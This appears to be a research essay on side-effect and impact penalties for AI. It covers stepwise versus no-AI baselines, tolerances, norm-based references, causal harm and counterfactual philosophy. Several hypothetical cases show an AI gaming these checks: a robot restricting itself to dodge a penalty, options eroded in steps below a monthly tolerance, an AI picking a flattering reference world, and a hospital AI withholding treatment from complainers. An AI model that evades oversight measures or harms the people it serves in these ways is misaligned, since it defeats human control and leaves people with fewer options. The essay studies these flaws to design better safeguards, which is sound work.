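In a comment on Vika's post, Armstrong objected that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent would give up some reward now to limit its own later choices.

His example is a robot that earns a reward for reaching a blue button, with a penalty for any change in how well it could reach a red one. The direct route is 8 squares long but carries a high penalty, and a detour of 46 squares carries a lower one. The robot does better than on either route by first blocking its own ability to move south for a while. It then can't reach the red button quickly from any square, so walking to the blue button no longer changes how well it could reach the red one. The robot is penalized only once, for the restriction.

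This is a defect, but not a reason to prefer a longer comparison, because the same trick works when the reference is the starting state or the world where the AI never acts. Measuring people's options also removes most of the trick's benefit, because whether the robot can move south usually makes little difference to the resident.

A similar problem, however, does come from renewing the reference. Suppose the robot pushes a heavy cabinet in front of the piano every Monday to clean behind it, then pushes it back. While the cabinet blocks the piano, the resident's attainable utility for making music drops from 0.6 to 0.5. A one-sided stepwise measure counts a loss of 0.1 each Monday and does not subtract it when the cabinet goes back, so the losses add up to 1.0 over ten Mondays. Throwing out the piano counts as a single loss of 0.6, because there is nothing left to lose afterward. If the reference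 is instead the world without this robot, where the piano is still there, its absence counts as a loss of 0.6 every Monday, or 6.0 over the same ten Mondays.

### One percent a month

Any practical test needs some tolerance, if only because estimates are never exact. *Core Safety Values* includes a variant of its penalty that ignores changes below a chosen margin. If the reference is constantly renewed, a large loss can go unpenalized when it happens in steps that each fall below the margin.

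Suppose people's options would stay constant without an AI, but the AI removes 1 percent of their remaining options each month. Every month, a test compares their options with what they would have been if the AI had stopped at the start of that month. The AI passes if the loss is no more than 2 percent.

| Time | Options left | Monthly test | Comparison with the world without this AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
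| 1 month | 99% | Passes | Passes |
| 3 months | 97% | Passes | Fails |
| 1 year | 89% | Passes | Fails |
| 5 years | 55% | Passes | Fails |
| 10 years | 30% | Passes | Fails |

The AI passes all 120 monthly tests but leaves people with about 30 percent of their options ($0.99^{120} \approx 0.30$). An AI that used the full tolerance would leave them with about 9 percent. When compared with the world without it, the AI fails in the third month, because that reference doesn't shrink along with people's actual options.

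A longer window helps a lot. A tolerance of 2 percent a year guarantees that at least 82 percent of people's options remain after ten years. To give the same guarantee, a monthly test would need a tolerance of only about 0.17 percent, which is probably far less than anyone could measure. Penalizing every loss, with no tolerance, doesn't solve the problem either, because the AI will carry on if the reward for each month's work exceeds the penalty for losing 1 percent.

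A more promising reply is to keep a running total of the monthly losses and stop the AI when the total reaches a limit. This needs only short predictions, so it keeps the main advantage of staying near the present. But consistent errors also add up. If the monthly estimates put the loss at 0.5 percent when it is really 1 percent, the running total after ten years will show people with 55 percent of their options left when they have only 30 percent.

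*Core Safety Values* handles gradual loss with a "control meter" that runs from 0, where people have full oversight of the AI, to 1, where they have none. Each action raises the meter by an amount the designers assign to it, plus random noise. The AI may not choose an action that is expected to raise the meter more than doing nothing would. This rules out steady erosion in principle, but it relies on the designers knowing in advance which actions erode oversight. The meter is also only a device for the paper's proof, and its guarantee is weak over long periods. If the AI commits none of the specified failures, the probability that the meter ever rises above a level $\lambda$ during $T$ steps is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. For a level of 0.9 and 120 steps, this bound is 0.997.

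### When stopping would be the disaster

Doing nothing is fairly harmless for a robot in a cupboard, but Krakovna and colleagues note that for an AI driving along a winding road, it means a crash at almost any moment. The measure compares everything the AI does with that crash, so it gives the AI no reason to avoid spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues add that the world where the AI never acted can have the same flaw, for instance if the AI takes over from a human driver while the car is already moving.

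A society that runs its power grids and hospitals on AI is like that car. Suppose people's attainable utility for getting treatment was 0.80 before a hospital adopted an AI and is 0.90 ten years later, when nobody on the staff can do the AI's work anymore. If the AI stopped, the value would fall to 0.20 in the first month, then recover to 0.70 over two years as the hospital hired and trained people. Now the AI starts withholding treatment from patients who complain about it, and the value drops to 0.50. Compared with stopping the AI, this looks like a gain of 0.30 when measured after one month, but a loss of 0.20 when measured after two years.

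A short time limit makes dependence look worse than it is, because it covers the chaos after a shutdown but not the recovery. The worse the first month after a shutdown would be, the more harm an AI can do before the measure shows a loss. An AI can create this dependence without planning to, because good service is enough to make people give up their alternatives.

Rollouts offer some protection while dependence is building up. If an AI took over an entire grid at once and the engineers left, the measure would compare a blackout with a working grid and show an enormous loss. But dependence usually grows through many small decisions. A hospital doesn't replace a scheduler who retires, and a medical school drops a course. Each additional day of good service makes a shutdown only slightly worse, and this small loss can fall below the monthly tolerance, as the 1 percent did.

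The stepwise reference can also make ordinary behavior look extraordinary. In an example from an online discussion of these measures, someone asks how much the other drivers on the road affect them. The stepwise reference compares the present with a world where all the other drivers suddenly go comatose. That would cause crashes everywhere and an enormous traffic jam, so everyone who simply keeps driving counts as constantly having a huge effect. Comparing with a world where the other drivers never left their garages avoids the crashes, but then the roads are always empty, and each driver counts as the reason nobody can drive at 120 miles an hour. Comparing drivers with what people expect of them, which is to drive normally, gives the intuitive answer.

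For a hospital, the natural equivalent is an orderly handover, in which the AI keeps working while people learn to take over. Researchers have proposed similar replacements for doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues mention following the road, and Lindner and colleagues mention a policy that experts know to be safe. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen. All of these seem better than a sudden stop. But somebody has to decide how long a handover should take and how much help the AI owes people during it, and they can't decide that by prediction alone.

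Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has raised a broader worry about limiting an AI's impact. In the bad future he considers most likely, increasingly powerful AI makes the world change faster and become more complicated, and people understand less and less of it. They have to rely on AI to achieve anything, so they lose the ability to choose their own direction. Christiano doubts that such a future involves more impact, in any objective sense, than a good one, since people also want AI to help them deal with a rapidly changing world. He thinks limits on impact would be most useful if people could build an AI that transforms the world, had agreed not to, and mainly feared doing so by accident, a situation he considers unlikely.

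A measure of people's options partly answers this, because losing the ability to choose a direction is a loss of options even if the two futures are otherwise equally dramatic. A monthly comparison could still miss that loss, since in any given month people may well be better off relying on the AI than doing without it. Rapid change also undermines the original reason for staying near the present. If a month comes to contain as much change as a decade once did, forecasting the next month may be no easier than forecasting the next decade used to be. The window would have to shrink to keep the forecast reliable, and if the loss tolerated in each window stayed the same, shorter windows would let more loss build up gradually.

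## The case for a reference set by norms instead of prediction

How long an AI should keep running a hospital while the staff relearn their jobs depends on what patients can fairly demand, and a better forecast wouldn't settle that. Norms could set the whole reference in the same way. A measure of lost options could compare what people can achieve with what they have been promised, or with what they could reasonably expect. A landlord who has agreed to heat a flat to 19 degrees breaks the agreement if it is only 15, and nobody has to calculate how warm the flat would have been under a different landlord.

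### A promised level

The simplest promise is a fixed level for each goal. If $L_g$ is the level promised for goal $g$, a one-sided measure becomes

$$\text{lost options} = \sum_{g} w_g \max\big(L_g - V_g(\text{actual world}),\; 0\big)$$

$L_g$ could be set to whatever people could achieve on the day the AI started. This is the same as the starting-state reference, and it gives the AI the same reason to interfere, because anything people later use up counts as a loss. A guaranteed minimum is lower, so people can use some things up without falling below it. If the minimum is enough food for the week, the resident can eat a sandwich and stay well above it, so the robot has no reason to hide the plate unless the cupboard is nearly empty.

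Neither level requires anyone to imagine a world without the AI, but neither responds to what would have happened there. Suppose two towns both start at 0.50 for "getting a good education", and the guaranteed minimum is 0.40. With invented numbers, twenty years later they might look like this:

| Town | Without this AI | Actual | Loss against starting level | Loss against minimum | Loss against world without this AI |
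| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growing | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Shrinking | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

In the growing town, the AI has prevented most of the progress people would have made, but this loss doesn't show up when we measure against either fixed level. In the shrinking town, the AI has prevented most of a decline, but if we measure against the starting level, we still count the remaining decline against the AI.

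If the promised level rises over time, the measured loss depends on the rate chosen. At 1 percent a year, the level reaches 0.61 after twenty years, and the growing town shows a loss of 0.06. At 2 percent a year, it reaches 0.74, and the loss is 0.19. Choosing the rate by forecasting the town's growth brings back the problem that the promise was supposed to avoid. Choosing it any other way leaves the size of the loss largely up to whoever picks the rate.

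### Worse off than what?

Political philosophers have argued about a very similar choice. John Locke held in the seventeenth century that people may claim unowned land or goods if they leave "enough and as good" for others. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, turned this proviso into a comparison, under which taking permanent ownership of something is illegitimate if it worsens the position of people who can no longer use it, unless the new owner compensates them. He then asked what their position should be compared with, writing "no worse off than they would be how?", and said that fixing the baseline needed more investigation than he could give it there.

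Nozick compared private ownership of a thing with leaving it free for everyone to use. This comparison is more a choice about what people are entitled to than a prediction, so it applies even if someone else would have claimed the thing the next day. He also excluded some losses, such as having fewer unowned things left to claim or facing competition from a new seller.

Nozick acknowledged that the resulting reference is low. He thought private property made a society so much more productive that the proviso would matter only in a catastrophe or on something like a desert island. For example, the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if he acquired it fairly and the other water holes dried up through no fault of his. An AI that people have come to depend on is in a similar position. But the duty covers only losses that leave people below the reference,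 and because the reference is low, they can lose a lot before it applies.

In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, the socialist philosopher Cohen (1986) argued that Nozick's condition is too lax because it compares private ownership only with a world where the resource stays open to all, when other possible worlds seem just as relevant. In his example, someone encloses a public beach, charges a dollar a day, and picks up the litter every night. Everyone who wants to use the beach would rather pay for the clean one than have the old one free, so Nozick's condition is satisfied. But the visitors might have organized the cleaning themselves for ten cents each, and compared with that, they are losing ninety cents a day.

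The philosopher Michael Otsuka, Cohen's student, put the objection more starkly in a passage quoted by the libertarian site Mises Wire. One person could take all the land as long as she hired everyone else at a wage that left them no worse off than hunters and gatherers. An AI, or the company running it, could take over most of an economy on similar terms and still pass a test with a low enough minimum. Mises Wire replies that the proviso only modifies a separate principle about how people acquire property. But Cohen had already pointed out that Nozick never specifies the normal process of acquisition, so nearly all of the justification has to come from the comparison. The reply is even weaker for an AI whose only instruction is a comparison, because there is no separate principle to modify.

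A higher reference can give equally extreme results. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* uses a proviso that compares the actual world with the closest possible one where the appropriator doesn't exist, which is much like the world without this AI. It concludes that nobody has ever validly appropriated any natural resources. Nozick thought violations of his own proviso would almost never occur. The two provisos differ in more than their reference, but conclusions this far apart should worry anyone who expects the right norm to be obvious.

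Nozick's treatment of patents is more useful. Suppose someone finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it. At first nobody is worse off, since nobody else would have found it. Over time it becomes more likely that somebody would have, so the finder's exclusive right should weaken. The same goes for inventions, but we lose the evidence of when someone else would have invented the same thing, because people rarely try to reinvent something they already know about. Nozick suggested a time limit on patents as a rule of thumb for how long independent discovery would have taken.

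A schedule agreed in advance could set the promised level for the growing town in the same way, by turning one rough forecast into a rule. Once an AI has solved a problem, people stop working on it, and nobody can observe how quickly they would have solved it themselves. The schedule would be wrong for some towns, but the AI would have less influence over it than over an estimate made twenty years later, when the only evidence comes from a world the AI has already changed.

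Nozick mentions the French socialist Charles Fourier, who argued that civilization owed people a guaranteed minimum because it had taken away their freedom to gather, pasture and hunt. Nozick thought this went too far, and that only people for whom civilization was a net loss were owed compensation. That is a reasonable point about justice, but identifying those people requires working out how each person would have lived without civilization. A minimum for everybody avoids this problem, but it also promises something to people who have lost nothing.

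### Harm below a default

A promised level leaves out who caused the shortfall, which is why the robot may interfere when food is short. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* combines a default with a test of causation. Let $x$ be what the agent did, $o$ the outcome, $u$ the person's utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and $d$ the default utility. The action harms the person if two conditions hold:

1. $u(o) < d$, so the person ends up below the default.
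2. There is an alternative action $x'$ such that doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than some better outcome $o'$.

The plain counterfactual account has no default, and it uses a simpler idea of causation, based only on whether the person would have been better off if the agent had done $x'$. In the paper's test, one can change the action while holding some other facts as they actually were.

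This matters in one of the paper's cases, where a military drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp without knowing whether it holds refugees or the rebels who are about to kill them. It bombs the refugees. The rebels would have killed them anyway, so on the plain account the drone harmed nobody. But because the bomb came first, the rebels in fact killed no one. The paper's test holds that fact fixed and removes the bomb. The refugees then live, so under this test the bombing caused their deaths. If the default is being alive, both conditions hold and the drone harmed them.

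The same test shows that a robot harms the resident when it smashes a vase the cat would have broken anyway. The cat didn't in fact break the vase, and if we hold that fixed, the resident could still have had flowers if the robot hadn't smashed it. The default value is therefore 0.9, and the actual value of 0.2 falls below it.

The choice of default can also stop something from counting as harm. Suppose someone decides not to tip a waiter, who would have been better off with the money. The plain account counts this as harm everywhere. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* suggests that it is harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The causal structure is the same in both places, and the utilities can be too, so the difference comes from the default.

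The second condition limits the default to what is possible. People's default may be to be alive and healthy, but a surgeon who can offer only temporary relief doesn't harm a patient by providing it, because nothing better was available.

This approach also has an advantage over specifying a default action, as Richens and colleagues do. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction, the doctor has harmed the patient, though not culpably. But if following the guidelines is the default action, the measured harm is zero by definition. Similarly, if an orderly hospital handover is the default action, it counts as harmless even when it goes disastrously wrong. If the reference were instead a promise about results, the failure would still count as harm.

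In their reply, Richens and colleagues object that the two conditions produce false positives, because an action that no one would call harmful can still cause an outcome below the default. For example, a self-driving car might be 8 seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. Its rules give the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to respond to an alert, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting him. Bob is mildly injured, which has a utility of 0.5. Hitting the vehicle would have had a utility of 0, and being unhurt a utility of 1. If we hold fixed that the car never hit the vehicle, steering into the fence caused the injury, so the two conditions classify the steering as harmful even though it saved Bob from something worse.

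*A Causal Analysis of Harm* handles this with a stricter category. An action strictly harms someone only if the alternative would not have turned out worse. The manufacturer, who recognizes only two options, steering into the fence and doing nothing, can say that Bob was harmed but not strictly harmed. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he would have swerved around the vehicle and escaped unhurt. If alerting him counts as an option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

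Whether Bob is right depends on what would have happened otherwise. So using a default still requires some prediction, at least if the measure tries to separate the AI's effects from everyone else's. But predicting what a driver would have done in 8 seconds is much easier than predicting several decades without AI. The difference in difficulty may be smaller for gradual changes to a society, since finding out who caused a fall in education can involve studying years of history.

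### What people expected

The participant who brought up the comatose drivers proposed using people's expectations as the reference for other agents too. This often gives the same answer as the stepwise reference. For example, people don't expect a particular stranger to steal their wallet, and a stranger who does nothing won't steal it. The two references give different answers when people rely on the agent to keep doing something.

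The hospital whose AI withholds treatment from patients who complain is such a case. The withholding looked like a gain when compared with a sudden shutdown. The fall from 0.90 to 0.50 counts as a loss on the first day if the reference is the service patients had come to expect, and nobody has to imagine the hospital without its AI.

The proposal's author offered it only as a way to predict what people would call a large impact, took no firm position on whether it would help prevent catastrophes, and agreed that there was no clear way to program it. Another participant pointed out that expectations also involve counterfactuals, since one has to work out how events would have gone if the agent had behaved as expected. People's expectations can also be inconsistent. Someone may be surprised by a friend's behavior yet feel they should have seen it coming.

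A more serious problem is that people's expectations adapt. After a year of withheld treatment, patients may expect 0.50, and the measured loss disappears. An AI that got steadily worse would look harmless as long as people's expectations fell at the same pace.

The word "expect" can refer here to what normally happens or to what morality requires. *Coercion*, an encyclopedia article by Kiener, traces this distinction to an earlier paper by Nozick. In one example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason. One day he says that he won't do it tomorrow if, and only if, the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, which Nozick called the statistical baseline, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes this case a threat.

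Patients who remember the old service would prefer it, so Nozick's rule would protect them. The rule is less reliable across generations, because people who grew up with an AI making their decisions might sincerely prefer that arrangement even though they have fewer options than their grandparents had. Critics of Nozick have also objected to giving the recipient's preference this role. "What people could reasonably expect" therefore has to mean something closer to what they are entitled to.

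But a reference set by norms may be circular. Kiener reports this charge against accounts that define coercion in moral terms. If losing an option just means having fewer options than the AI ought to leave, then an AI instructed not to reduce options still doesn't know how many it ought to leave. The best solution is to write down concrete entitlements beforehand, such as access to a human doctor or a working off switch. People would argue about the morality while drafting the list, and the AI would only have to check the list.

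### Who sets the norm

In the discussion under Krakovna's post about the car and the pedestrian, a reader suggested judging the reference before penalizing departures from it. Departing from inaction should be penalized only if inaction is acceptable, which it isn't when it means killing a pedestrian. Krakovna replied that a baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what should happen, so that the AI isn't penalized for effects it didn't cause. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input tailored to each environment, which these measures are designed to avoid.

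This is a strong objection to a promised level on its own, because such a level doesn't filter out anything. It is weaker against *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, where the test of causation does the filtering and the default only determines which shortfalls matter. A purely descriptive default has also been hard to find. For a car on a winding road or an AI running a power grid, somebody has to decide whether "by default" means letting go of the wheel, following the road or handing over the controls, and that decision depends partly on what the agent is supposed to do.

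A reference set based on norms still needs a lot of human input. A list of guaranteed options is much shorter than a list of everything people value, but somebody has to write it, update it and decide what happens when two guarantees conflict. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* gives no general method for choosing defaults and accepts that reasonable people will disagree, for instance about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain causes harm. It presents this as an advantage, because it shows where the disagreement lies. That may be enough for a court, where a judge can hear both sides, but an AI that has to act within hours needs an answer.

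One compromise is to use different references for different questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer, who favored a moral baseline for coercion, held that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. A guaranteed minimum could protect the options people most need, even from an AI that intervenes drastically to rescue them, while a comparison with the world without this AI could identify losses above that minimum. This requires both a norm and a forecast, but a forecasting error could no longer justify taking away the most basic options.

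The people who set the norm may also have a stake in it. In another case from *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a hospital uses a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall but sometimes misses an operable tumor. A patient dies after such a miss, and the family and the hospital agree that a doctor would probably have caught the tumor. The family compares the death with what a human diagnosis would have achieved. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy, so only outcomes possible under that policy should count. If the hospital sets the default, the missed tumor won't count as a harm.

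## Does a distant no-AI world have definite content?

When a hospital's AI system misses a tumor, the family can ask what a doctor would probably have seen on the same scan. It is much harder to say what medicine in that city would look like after fifty years without AI. The worry that nobody can know what such a world would be like is easily confused with the worry that there is nothing to know, because there is no particular way that world would have turned out.

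If there is a fact about what the reference world would be like and we just don't know it, better evidence can correct a wrong estimate. Without such a fact, an AI or the company running it could choose whichever reference world makes its record look best, and nobody could show that the choice was mistaken.

In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, the philosopher Alan Hájek retells a pair of stories by Robert Stalnaker that separate the two worries. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and a thief runs off with it before they see how it landed. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads, and Tweedledum is sure of tails. Neither has any evidence, but one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker saw little reason to say that either must be right. Hájek thinks both are wrong, because nothing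 about a fair coin could make it true that it would have landed one way rather than the other.

### The closest world

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened. As Hájek explains in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), most philosophers accept some version of an account that Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970. On this account, "If the robot had stayed in its cupboard, the vase would have survived" is true if the vase survives in the possible world that is most like ours except that the robot stays in its cupboard. A world where an earthquake also hits the house doesn't count, because it differs from ours more than it needs to.

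Stalnaker assumed that there is always exactly one closest world. Lewis allowed ties, and counted a claim about what would have happened as true only if it holds in all the closest worlds. He considered what would have happened if the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots. They might both have been French or both Italian, and neither possibility seems closer. So Lewis counts "they would both have been French" as false and "they would have had the same nationality" as true. Stalnaker later counted the first statement as indeterminate, because it is true on one way of breaking the tie and false on the other.

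On this account, the world without AI has definite content wherever the closest such worlds are alike. If we imagine a household robot not working for one afternoon, those worlds are alike in nearly everything that matters to the resident. Over fifty years without AI, they could differ in who governs and which diseases have a cure.

Choosing the closest world without the AI can also mislead. Suppose an AI has left voters with almost no say in how their country is run. If we judge similarity by the whole of history, the closest world without the AI may be one where a military government left them with just as little. The measure would then miss the loss, because the reference world shares it. Lewis later defined similarity more technically, giving most weight to the laws of nature and to an exact match with our history before the change, which helps with cases like this. Hájek makes the more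 basic objection that similarity is the wrong test. He regards a typical counterfactual as a prediction made from an earlier moment, in which we change something and ask how events would unfold from there.

### A hundred million tosses

Hájek concludes that most of the counterfactuals people utter are false. A blog post, *Most Counterfactuals are False* (2007), summarizes the core of his argument in two steps. If B might not have happened, it is false that B would have happened. Any chance of B not happening, however small, means that B might not have happened. In quantum mechanics, there is a minute chance that a billiard ball will pass straight through the ball it hits, so it is strictly false that the second ball would have started rolling if the first had hit it.

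Hájek argues that we can't ignore such tiny chances, using the example of a coin that has a one-in-a-million chance of landing tails. If we could ignore that chance, we could say that the coin would land heads on the first toss, on the second, and so on for 100 million tosses, so it would never land tails. But we should expect about 100 tails, and the chance of getting none is about $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$.

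A fifty-year history contains an enormous number of steps, and at each one a single outcome may be by far the most likely. But a forecaster who describes a distant reference world by always choosing the most likely outcome ends up with a history in which nothing surprising ever happens, and that history had almost no chance of occurring.

Some philosophers defend ordinary counterfactuals by positing extra facts. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, argues that primitive, unobservable facts about what would have happened make such statements true. Hájek rejects this view in *Contra counterfactism*, and in his 2025 paper he objects that it requires a separate fact for every situation that could have arisen, plus further facts about how those facts would have differed.

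An AI that has to avoid reducing people's options doesn't need to decide whether these facts exist, because it can't use facts that nobody can observe. Either way, it has to rely on chances. Hájek himself wants to replace closest worlds with conditional chances, and a claim like "if someone had tossed the coin, it would have had a 50 percent chance of landing heads" can be plainly true. He also thinks it is often fine to assert a counterfactual that is strictly false. So his argument weakens the no-AI reference less than its title suggests. Even if it isn't true that the city would have kept its medical school, it can still be true that the city would very probably have kept it.

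### Weather, choices and births

Probabilities over fifty years can still be spread across very different outcomes, because small causes can have large effects. A fickle voter's breakfast, for example, could decide an election. Armstrong and Levinstein note that when an AI can't predict something well, it tends to assign it similar probabilities in the worlds with and without the AI, which helps to separate accidental effects from deliberate ones.

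Even in a deterministic world, the laws of physics would settle what followed from each breakfast only if the breakfast were described exactly, so chaos involves more than ignorance. Hájek quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, who points out that "if you had tossed the coin" doesn't specify the toss in nearly enough detail. Similarly, many arrangements of the unstable gas's molecules would block an AI's starting signal, and each could lead to different weather a few months later. Even this very precise version of the world without this AI is therefore a large collection of histories.

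Human choices are a second source of drift, and political philosophers have faced this problem in arguments about reparations. Pomona College's *Who Owes What?* (2021), a political philosophy course page, starts with a thief who steals Tom's bicycle and gives it to Harry. Harry should return it, or give it to Tom's heir if Tom has died. Unpaid wages from slavery are a harder case because there is no particular object to return. Nozick proposed estimating what people would own if the injustice had never happened, then changing what they actually own to match.

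In *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that this depends on choices nobody ever made. A worker who had received fair wages might have bought land that made the grandchildren rich, or lost everything in a bad investment. Waldron also doubts that there is any fact about a free choice before someone makes it. Assuming that everybody would have chosen sensibly would give an answer, but Pomona College notes that this fits badly with Nozick's own theory, in which only actual choices transfer property. For example, I don't owe you anything just because I would have paid you to sing me to sleep had I known how well you sing.

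A measure of options avoids part of this problem because it covers what people could achieve if they tried, not what they would have chosen to do. To know whether residents could have seen a human doctor, we don't need to know who would have made an appointment, but we do need to know whether there would have been any doctors. That depends on whether earlier voters would have kept the medical school open. Because people's options depend partly on earlier choices, Waldron's problem recurs with each decade.

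The third source of drift is that different people would be alive. Who someone is depends on which sperm and egg met, and a small delay would have brought a different pair together. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger can alter the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds, so that another person is born. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. An AI that changes where people work, when they go home and whom they meet will soon change who is born in nearly every case. After fifty years, hardly anyone under fifty in the actual world would exist in the reference world.

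This undermines a rule that seemed necessary earlier. The measure had to compare each person's situation in the two worlds, to stop an AI from taking everything from one person in ten and making up for it with gains to the rest. But a forty-year-old who doesn't exist in the reference world has no situation there to compare. An AI company could say that such people have lost nothing, however few options they have, because they would never have lived without the AI. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

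His own response, for cases where the same number of people live either way, was that it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. We can adapt this to options by comparing the tenth of the population with the fewest options in the actual world to the tenth with the fewest in the reference world, then the next tenth, and so on. This measure would detect an AI that took all the options from one person in ten, because the bottom tenth would have none, but it would miss an AI that only changed who was at the bottom. That would be a serious gap over one year, when the same people exist in both worlds, but it seems acceptable for people who exist in only one of them.

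### A ban, a war or a dead end

These three problems arise however the AI came to be missing. Specifying what removed it is a separate problem. A failed signal can remove one AI while leaving almost everything else that day unchanged. No event that small could remove every advanced AI, because dozens of laboratories in several countries work on similar methods, and if one fails, the others carry on.

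A world could lack AI for several reasons, and people's options fifty years later would depend on which one. Governments could have banned the technology, but a lasting worldwide ban needs inspectors, limits on computing power, and considerable trust or coercion between states. A war could have destroyed the factories that make advanced chips, along with much else. Or the methods might have stopped improving, leaving a world with ordinary computers everywhere. People's options would also depend on the date, since a dead end in the 1950s would have changed the history of computing far more than one in the 2020s.

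Picking whichever of these worlds is closest to ours doesn't settle the matter. Hájek asked people about the sentence "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy". Nearly everyone thought it false, although most of them could presumably imagine being in Rome more easily. To be true, the sentence has to hold for both cities. The essay *unspecific antecedents* discusses similar cases without the word "or". For example, "If Bob had wine, his medication would cause a severe reaction" seems to imply that red wine would cause one. Likewise, anyone who claims that people would run their own hospitals if there were no advanced AI seems committed to saying that they would do so under a ban, after a war and after a dead end.

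### America without railroads

Economic historians have tried before to estimate how history would have gone without a major technology. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel asked how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railroads, which many historians had thought indispensable. He calculated what it would have cost to move that year's farm products by river, canal and wagon instead, including the cost of slower journeys and of waterways that freeze in winter. The extra cost came to a little under 3 percent of national output. Fogel also sketched about 5,000 miles of canals that engineers could have built, which would have reduced the extra cost further.

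The estimate is fairly definite because Fogel assumed that the same goods would travel between the same places and changed only the means of transport. This overstates the railroads' value, because farmers who had never had railroads would have settled nearer the water. Fogel accepted this because he wanted to show that even a generous estimate was small.

Applied to AI, the same method would also make the technology look better than it was, which would hide the losses we want to measure. Suppose a city has relied on AI for fifty years, and we remove the AI but hold everything else fixed. The residents' options without AI look very poor because the city has no medical school and few doctors, so they seem to have lost little to AI. But the city lacks these things because it came to depend on AI. To measure what people have lost, we would have to imagine that the city had never closed its medical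 school, and Fogel's calculation leaves out this kind of change.

Fogel did speculate about larger changes, including the possibility that Americans without railroads would have developed motor vehicles sooner. Jon Elster, a philosopher and social theorist, attacked this step in *Logic and Society* (1978). Supporting the claim about motor vehicles requires a theory of how inventions come about. But the better that theory is, the more likely it is to imply that somebody was bound to build railroads, given steam engines, iron and a large country with goods to move. That would rule out the world without railroads that the theory was supposed to describe.

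Elster's objection seems to apply even more strongly to a world without any advanced AI. To say how medicine would have developed there, we need a theory of how researchers respond to cheap computing and large amounts of data. A good theory probably implies that some of them would have built advanced AI. We then have to give up either the reference world or part of the theory, and weakening the theory would leave us no grounds for saying anything about medicine. Supposing that a signal failed is easier to defend, because our theories of medicine and invention allow a wire to fail. Elster held that an imagined history has to branch off from the real one at a point when it was still possible, which rules out simply deleting a technology from the year 2050.

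### Dividing zero by zero

Elster's dilemma has an exact counterpart in probability theory. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One danger is that its predictions could influence what they predict, as when a forecast changes an election result. They therefore suggest asking it what would happen if its answer had no effect, for instance because someone deleted the answer immediately. That scenario is a small version of the world without this AI.

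The probability of an outcome $B$, given a hypothesis $A$, is

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

If $A$ contradicts what the system knows, $P(A \text{ and } B)$ and $P(A)$ are both zero, so any value of $P(B \mid A)$ between 0 and 1 satisfies the equation $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(B \mid A) \times P(A)$. Bengio and colleagues warn that training can't penalize the system for picking one value over another, and that a hidden goal could influence the choice. They compare this lack of constraint to the principle in logic that anything follows from a contradiction.

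An AI's data about the 2020s include extensive evidence of advanced AI, including its own existence. If we ask it to take everything it has learned as given and also suppose that nobody ever built advanced AI, the supposition contradicts the data. It could then answer that people would have had excellent hospitals or none, and neither answer would be an error. To get a meaningful answer, we have to tell the AI which evidence to set aside by naming an event and a date, keeping what was true before it, and letting the rest vary. For example, we could ask it to suppose that AI methods had stopped improving in 2015, rather than just that there were no AI today. The 2015 scenario can have a probability above zero, given what people knew then.

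Bengio and colleagues also propose a safeguard that rejects impossible hypotheses and those whose probability falls below a small threshold, since a capable system might exploit them too. This safeguard could reject the failed signal, which Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately made very improbable. But a blocked wire is a rare event that we understand well, and its consequences don't depend on why the gas blocked it. A spontaneous worldwide agreement to abandon AI might be more probable but much less clear. Whether a hypothesis is rejected should therefore depend on how well we understand the event as well as how likely it is.

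### Comparing the spread of possible futures

If there is no single no-AI history, the most natural reply is to compare probability distributions over a limited set of features instead. The features have to be fairly coarse. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if each world is described completely, one standard measure of the distance between the two distributions is infinite, because the AI's presence is certain in one and impossible in the other.

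The features also have to be the right ones. In an example that Naiff and Goel repeat, an AI works out that its actions have left the Earth slightly unbalanced and that this will displace the planets in a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. If the features are people's attainable utilities for a range of goals, displacing the planets counts only if somebody's goals depend on them.

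To see whether this still works after decades, suppose people's attainable utility for "changing how our city is run" is 0.60 today. In the world without this AI, it moves up or down at random each year, with no trend and a standard deviation of 0.02. After fifty years the average is still 0.60, and the standard deviation has grown to about 0.14. If the actual value is then 0.40, people have lost 0.20 on average, and there was about a 92 percent chance that they would have done better without the AI. This result is useful even though there is no fact about which of those futures they would have had.

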